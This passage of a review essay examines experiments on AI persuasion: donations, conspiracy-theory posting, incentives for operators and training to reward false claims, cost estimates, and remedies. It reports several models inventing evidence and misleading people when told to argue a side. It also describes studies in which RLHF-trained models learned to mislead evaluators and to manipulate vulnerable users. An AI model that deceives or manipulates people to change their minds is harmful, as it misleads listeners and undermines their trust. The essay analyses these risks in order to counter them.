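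About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 bonus and the same choice. Neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this donation. The difference between them was 1.4 pence, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0, so a lasting advantage as large as the original 14.7 pence is very unlikely. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up or the one on attitudes.

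The fading of a persuasive effect matters less for actions than for attitudes. A change of opinion that disappears before an election wins no votes, but a charity keeps the money from a first donation and a petition keeps its signatures. Someone who needs a person to act only once, as a fraudster often does, can succeed with an effect that lasts ten minutes. Regular giving needs a lasting effect, because the donor has to keep agreeing with the original decision.

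The stakes were also very low, since people gave away part of a pound they had just received. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the results may differ for votes, large donations or medical decisions. People probably look harder for reasons to refuse when asked for a month's wages. That might make honest evidence more important, or make pressure more useful to a persuader who has no good evidence.

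### Posting about conspiracy theories

Sharing a claim in public is another kind of action, and here the truth did have an advantage. In their fourth study, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked 1,272 Americans to write a social media post about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of, and to rate from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to share it. Participants did this before and after a conversation with a model that argued for or against the theory and was free to invent evidence. For ethical reasons, nobody published the posts.

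Five language models then scored each post from 0 (against the theory) to 100 (for it), and the researchers used the median. To check these scores, one of the researchers scored 150 posts without knowing which conversation the writer had had. The researcher's scores and the models' scores agreed 87% of the time on whether a post was for or against the theory. In the simplest version of the results, a person counts as willing to post if they rated their likelihood of sharing above 50.

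After hearing the case against a theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22.2. The case for a theory had much less influence on posts, although three of the four models raised belief substantially:

| Model told to argue for the theory | Conversations in which it did so | False claims | Change in belief (points) | Change in share willing to post in favour (percentage points) |
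|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 | +8.8 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 | +8.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 | About +4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 | −20.8 |

None of the three increases in posting was statistically significant, though those for Claude and Grok came close. A higher share of false claims did not go with more posting either. Of the three models that argued for the theories, Gemini had the highest share of false claims and the smallest effect on posts. As with belief, this comparison is only suggestive because the models are so different.

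Costello, Pelrine and colleagues report that when the model argued its assigned side, arguing against a theory changed sharing about three times as much as arguing for one. Across all conversations, the ratio was 28 to 1.

The difference comes mainly from GPT-5.2. When told to argue for a theory, the model argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and openly refused in another 15.6%. The larger ratio counts all of these conversations as attempts to promote a theory, because everyone stays in their randomly assigned group.

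The figures in the table show roughly how this works. The average increase in posting for Claude, Grok and Gemini is about 7.1 points, and 23.9 ÷ 7.1 gives a ratio of about 3.4. Including GPT-5.2's fall of 20.8 points lowers the four-model average to about 0.1. Dividing by a number so close to zero produces a very large ratio, and a slightly different measure of sharing could make that ratio, like the published 28, several times larger or smaller.

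The ratio of three is therefore the better guide to how people respond when a model does promote a conspiracy theory, but it leaves out refusals, which may not be random. The ratio of 28 describes what happened with this set of models. It would shrink if GPT-5.2 complied more often, even if people responded to the arguments in the same way.

People whose belief changed more also tended to change their posts more, but the correlation was only moderate, at 0.41 when the model argued for a theory and 0.34 when it argued against one. These correlations compare individual people, unlike those in the petition experiments, so the two sets of figures do not conflict. The asymmetry in sharing was just as large among people whose belief had not moved towards the model's side. Some of them may have kept their belief but become less willing to defend it in public.

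Costello, Pelrine and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious about what they share than about what they privately believe, because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. Someone with a new suspicion may raise their private rating from 50 to 70 but still not risk looking foolish in front of friends. A good objection, by contrast, gives people an immediate reason not to post.

The posts were still only statements of intention, which can predict behaviour poorly. However, the researchers cite earlier work in which people's stated willingness to share articles matched what they shared online, so the measure is probably informative. Their explanation, that people fear looking foolish, also applies only to actions that others can see. Someone who acts on a false belief by voting, skipping a vaccination or sending money to a stranger may do so in private, where that fear offers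 little protection.

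## What the findings imply about incentives to manipulate

In most of these experiments nobody told the model to lie, yet many of its claims were false. Campaigns, companies and fraudsters can use the same methods, and they have far more at stake than researchers do. The results suggest that anyone who rewards a model only for changing minds will get false claims along with true ones, and will have little reason to remove the false ones.

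### The argument in steps

The argument applies to an operator, meaning whoever sets up a model and gives it a goal, and to a training process that adjusts a model towards higher scores. It runs as follows:

1. The operator or the training process rewards changed minds.
2. A model that makes more claims changes more minds.
3. On any subject, the model eventually runs short of good true claims.
4. Listeners do not penalise false claims.
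5. A false claim therefore earns about as much reward as a true one, and nothing in the reward protects accuracy.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. The reward model in the Levers study shows that a working process can score replies only for persuasion. The finding that listeners don't penalise falsehood is fairly well supported, at least for paid participants who could not easily check anything. More claims tend to go with more persuasion, but nobody has randomised the number of claims.

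The idea that true claims run out has the least support. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, David Rand says a model that has run out of accurate evidence "has to start grasping at straws". But in the US election experiment, later messages were more accurate than earlier ones. The argument still works if false claims are merely easier to produce than true ones. A model can invent a housing statistic as it writes, but finding a real one takes a search that may turn up nothing useful.

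These findings don't show that a model gets more reward for lying than for telling the truth. Suppose a conversation contains T true claims and F false ones, and each claim moves the listener by b points. The reward is then b × (T + F). Replacing a true claim with a false one leaves the reward unchanged, but adding a false claim where there would otherwise be no claim raises it by b. Replacing true claims with false ones would increase the reward only if a false claim moved the listener more than the true claim it replaced.

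*Language models are persuasive*, Stafford's essay on the Levers study and the election experiments, likens this indifference to bullshit in the philosophical sense, which is speech chosen for how it sounds, whether or not it is true. A liar has to keep track of the truth to avoid it, which a model selected only for persuasion does not have to do.

### What the false claims are worth

Figures from the Levers study, a preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, allow a rough estimate of how much persuasive effect an operator would lose by being accurate. The 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive contained 22.1 claims on average, and 29.7% of those were inaccurate, or about 6.6 per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, removing the inaccurate claims would reduce the effect by about 2 points.

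These conversations moved attitudes by 15.9 points, so an operator who cut every false claim without replacing them would keep about 13.9 points, or seven-eighths of the effect. The slope's 95% interval (0.23 to 0.38) implies a loss of 1.5 to 2.5 points.

Two points is a small part of 15.9, but it is nearly as much as the information instruction added (2.29 points) or the reward model added among open models (2.32 points). Someone who would build a reward model for a gain of that size might not willingly give up two points.

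One of the estimate's three assumptions is that the effect is linear, so that the twentieth claim adds as much as the second. The debater study suggests diminishing returns. If so, the last few claims add less, and a model loses less persuasiveness by being honest than the estimate implies.

Another assumption is that claims are interchangeable. This would be wrong if the false claims accounted for most of the persuasion. A case for a cover-up might contain ten true details about dates and places and one invented memo, and be unconvincing without the memo. The false claims could also persuade less than the true ones, if the model used its best true points first and added false ones as padding.

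The remaining assumption is that the slope of 0.30 still applies when sentences are deleted from a single style of argument. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated it by comparing the eight instructions, so it describes differences between whole styles. If an instruction to use facts also makes a model sound better organised, part of the 0.30 comes from the organisation and would remain after the deletions. The calculation also extrapolates far beyond the study's average of 5.6 claims per conversation.

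Other assumptions give different answers:

| Assumption | Points lost by deleting 6.6 false claims |
|---|---|
| Each claim is worth 0.30 points | 2.0 |
| Each claim is worth 0.17 points, the debater study's rate | 1.1 |
| Each doubling of the number of claims adds 2.6 points | 1.3 |
| Each false claim is worth twice the usual 0.30 points | 3.9 |
| The whole 15.9 points comes from claims, in equal shares | 4.7 |
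| The model replaces each false claim with an equally good true one | 0 |

The estimate of 2.6 points per doubling of claims comes from the experiment that limited models to the debaters' length and speed. The limit reduced the number of claims from about 37 to 12 and lowered persuasion by 4.2 points. Because it changed more than the number of claims, the estimate is probably too high.

Under most of these assumptions, an accurate model would still be more persuasive than the study's average conversation, which moved attitudes by 9.4 points. But the calculation concerns policy issues on which both sides have true things to say, so it does not apply to an operator whose case is false.

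### How the operator's aim changes the incentive

A health agency that wants people to accept a safe vaccine can draw on many true claims, so it has little need to lie. Someone selling a fake cure has almost no true claims to support it, so they must lie, mislead with true statements, or apply pressure.

In the conspiracy experiments, instructing GPT-4o to be truthful did not detectably reduce its persuasive effect when it argued against the theories, but cut the effect by 62% when it argued for them. In the conversations where the model complied, the reduction was still about 36%, roughly three times the one-eighth estimated for policy issues. The people with a positive incentive to lie are therefore mainly those with a bad case, who are also the least likely to instruct a model to be truthful.

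Most political campaigns are somewhere in between. Each side of an argument about rents or taxation has real evidence, and an operator might lose only a point or two by sticking to it. Even so, a campaign that needs to win over opponents could be tempted to invent evidence. Yeo and colleagues found that invented or misleadingly selected data beat factual arguments only among people who held the opposite view. Opponents also have the furthest to move, and in the most persuasive conversations of the Levers study, those who initially disagreed shifted by about 26 points.

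An operator who wants signatures or money has less reason to offer facts, since facts about the issue did worst at getting people to sign petitions. Pressure and emotion may work better here, though the experiment did not establish this, and honest help with planning did about as well. Fact-checking would also protect people less, because an appeal to guilt may contain no factual claim to check. A fraudster who needs only one bank transfer has the least reason to avoid manipulation.

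### Training on user approval

Developers also train models using people's ratings of replies. People can only rate a reply by how good it seems to them, so one that merely seems right earns the same rating as one that is right. Training can therefore reward misleading replies even when nobody wants the user to believe anything in particular.

Two papers from 2024 demonstrated the problem. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al.) found that models trained with a standard method based on human feedback became better at convincing evaluators with limited time that their answers were correct, but no better at the tasks themselves. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams et al.) found that models trained on ratings from simulated users learned to manipulate the users who were vulnerable to it, even when these were only 2%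 of the total. The models behaved properly with everyone else, so an average across all users would barely show the manipulation.

Smith, Eslami and colleagues warn in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) that training on people's preferences can inadvertently reward agreeable replies, which reinforce users' existing views and may make them more dependent on AI advice. They also cite earlier experiments in which models with a hidden objective steered users towards harmful financial and emotional decisions without being told which tactics to use.

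In their conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues found that people rated the model promoting a conspiracy theory as more informative and more collaborative than the one debunking it. If a developer had used those ratings as a reward, training would have favoured the model that misled people.

It is much less clear how often this happens in the chatbots people use. Simulated users may be easier to manipulate than real ones, and people with more time to check an answer catch more mistakes. The 2024 experiments show what can happen when a model is rewarded for little besides approval, but developers of most commercial models also reward other things, including accuracy.

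### Are the results good news about human reason?

Stafford draws a much more hopeful conclusion from the same evidence. He thinks the models persuade as people do, by citing evidence and making arguments, with no secret technique, and that relevant facts matter more than most of the tricks psychologists have studied. Ethan Porter, who researches politics and data at George Washington University, told Scientific American that the results contradict the pessimistic view that people reject facts that conflict with their existing beliefs.

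The experiments partly support this. Removing evidence cut the models' persuasive effect by more than half in every test, and personalisation added little. But the philosopher Adina Roskies adds, in the same article, that apparent facts sway people whether or not those facts are accurate. People's responsiveness to evidence reflects well on human reason only if better evidence persuades them more, and in these experiments true claims were not clearly more persuasive than false ones.

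Listeners may have been reasoning sensibly from claims that were sometimes false. Someone who can't check a claim has to judge it by its source. If the source is right about four times in five, as the models were on average, it makes sense to give each of its claims some weight, and the listener can't tell which ones deserve less. Listeners who can't check claims therefore depend on noticing when a source becomes less reliable.

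Stafford argues that models persuade because people give them the benefit of the doubt, and he expects people to notice when models push lies and stop trusting them. He compares models to books, which people have been able to fill with lies for centuries without readers coming to believe whatever they read.

In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, people followed Claude's wrong advice less often as the quiz went on, which is some evidence that misleading people becomes less effective over time. But about half of the advice in that quiz was wrong. When falsehoods were rarer, listeners' suspicions were almost unrelated to how many of the claims were inaccurate. In the conspiracy experiments, trust in AI rose more among people the model had misled.

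Even if trust does fall in the long run, the operator who caused the fall may not suffer from it. If an anonymous campaign runs a dishonest chatbot and people learn to distrust chatbots in general, the campaign keeps the votes it gained, and the distrust harms the operators of every other chatbot. A company that sells an assistant under its own name has more to lose. Loss of trust should therefore restrain well-known developers more than the people who use their models, and should have little effect on operators who plan to disappear afterward.

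Stafford also notes that voters usually hear from both sides, and that their beliefs may drift back towards whatever shaped them in the first place. The effects decayed within months, which supports the second point. Opposing persuaders may well cancel out each other's effect on votes, but false beliefs do not cancel in the same way. A voter who hears six false claims from each campaign has heard twelve false claims, even if she votes as she would have anyway.

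### Attention, reach and cost

Simon accepts that models can persuade but doubts that this will matter as much as some people fear. He says persuading people is easier than getting their attention, which researchers paid for in the experiments.

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate what it costs to get people's attention. They began with two experiments. In one, a chatbot based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed views on immigration about as much as a three-minute video of a teacher, both immediately and five weeks later. In the other, a newer Claude model was no more persuasive than real 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements.

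The researchers then bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk to a chatbot. One version offered $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (about 0.9%) wrote at least two messages.

The cost of persuading one voter is the cost of reaching a person divided by the chance of lastingly changing their mind. With the $1 offer, a conversation cost $2.64. Chen and colleagues assumed a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, which gives a cost of about $53 per persuaded voter ($2.64 ÷ 0.05).

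| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter | Estimated reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 | 21,000 votes from 42 million viewers |
| Chatbot, through an advertisement | $3.68 | 5 | $74 | – |
| Chatbot, through an advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 | 57,000 votes from 130 million people |
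| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 | 5,500 votes from 110,000 people |

Simon cites nearly the same range as a sign that persuasion has become cheap, but the comparison with advertising depends heavily on assumptions. Chen and colleagues assumed that a YouTube advertisement would be only 1% as effective in real life as in their experiment, the lowest figure that any of 12 experts gave them. They assumed that the chatbot would lose none of its effectiveness, which they acknowledge may overstate its effect. The experts' median estimate for advertisements was 14%. At that rate, an advertisement would have a lasting effect of 0.7 points and cost about $7 per persuaded voter, making the chatbot far more expensive.

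Better models would lower the chatbot's cost per persuaded voter. The chatbot raised support for the immigration policy by about 13 points in the first experiment, and newer models raised it by about 20 in the same team's 2026 test. If the lasting effect grew in proportion, the cost would fall by about a third. However, better models still would not get more people to start a conversation.

Simon has a good case that reach limits what a campaign can achieve with its own chatbot. But limited reach does not necessarily weaken the incentive to manipulate. Scarce attention may even strengthen it, because an operator who has paid $2.64 for a conversation wants as much from it as possible. If removing false claims reduced the effect by one-eighth, as in the estimate for policy issues, the cost per persuaded voter would rise from $53 to about $60.

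Some operators don't have to buy attention because they already have an audience. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six leading chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025. The companies that run these chatbots could reach those users directly, and so could anyone who paid the companies for influence over the answers. None of these experiments tested an assistant that slips persuasion into ordinary help, so it is unclear whether the effects would be as large. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users grow to trust them.

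An operator can also persuade people without a conversation. In the Levers study, a static 200-word message from GPT-4o moved attitudes by 6.1 points, about two-thirds as much as a full conversation with the same model. People can see such a message in an ordinary feed without agreeing to talk to a chatbot.

### Exposure and safeguards

Fear of being caught might restrain an operator even if listeners don't notice the manipulation. Rivals and journalists check campaign advertisements for errors, and a campaign caught lying can lose more than it gained. This fear is a weaker restraint on chatbot operators because, as Daily Maverick's *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* (2026) points out, each conversation is private and watchdogs never see it.

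Privacy protects small operations better than large ones. A campaign that held a million conversations like the most persuasive ones in the Levers study would make more than six million false claims, and some recipients would take screenshots. A fraudster with a few hundred targets runs a much smaller risk of exposure, as does an operator who tells each person a different falsehood.

Developers' safeguards can stop some operators. GPT-5.2 nearly always refused to promote conspiracy theories, although Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually agreed. An operator who meets a refusal can switch to another model or run an openly available one himself. When Hackenburg and colleagues added their reward model to a version of Llama 3.1 small enough to run on a laptop, its persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.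 They regard the increase as a lower bound because the reward model was used only to select among replies written under the same instruction.

### Which remedies follow

If the problem is that the reward leaves out accuracy, a developer could subtract a penalty of p points for each false claim. The reward would then be b × (T + F) − p × F. Adding a false claim would change the reward by b − p, so false claims would lower the reward if p were larger than b. With the slope from the Levers study, a penalty of just over 0.30 points per false claim would be enough to do this.

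In practice the penalty would have to be higher, because no checker finds every falsehood. If it caught half of them, the average penalty per false claim would be p ÷ 2, so p would have to exceed 0.60. But if the checker also flags surprising true claims, a heavy penalty would teach the model to avoid those too.

A simpler version needs no retraining. The system that picks the most persuasive of 12 replies could first discard any that fail a fact-check. Fine-tuning in the Levers study made models more accurate without making them less persuasive, which is some evidence that greater accuracy need not reduce persuasiveness much.

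Scoring claims one by one would still miss paltering, and might encourage it. A model penalised for false statements but rewarded for persuading people of a false conclusion will do best by making true statements that mislead. To detect this, developers would have to test whether a conversation makes people's beliefs more accurate, using questions with known answers. They could also count manipulative cues, as the Google DeepMind study did.

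These measures suit operators who have no particular wish to deceive and who may accept accuracy even if it makes their models a point or two less persuasive. They will not restrain someone who gains from a falsehood, so others would have to impose or verify them. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* recommends robust evaluation standards, openness about how developers train their models, and care with any optimisation that might affect influence or truthfulness. Openness about training matters because outsiders cannot see which reward a developer has chosen.

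Legal standards of truthfulness would go further, but they would need a body to decide what is true. *Truthful AI* (2021) warns that a government or other group could capture that body for propaganda or censorship, or that its rulings could become a fixed official view. It therefore favours rules that aim only to prevent egregious untruths and that apply to AI systems, not to human speech. Such rules would cover an invented hospital trial but probably not a slanted selection of real trials.

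Labels can also help listeners during a conversation. In a test by Smith and colleagues with 488 participants, labels that exposed a model's manipulative tactics and hidden incentives reduced belief change by 78%. An operator who means to manipulate people will not add such labels, so someone else would have to, such as the maker of the app or browser where the conversation takes place.
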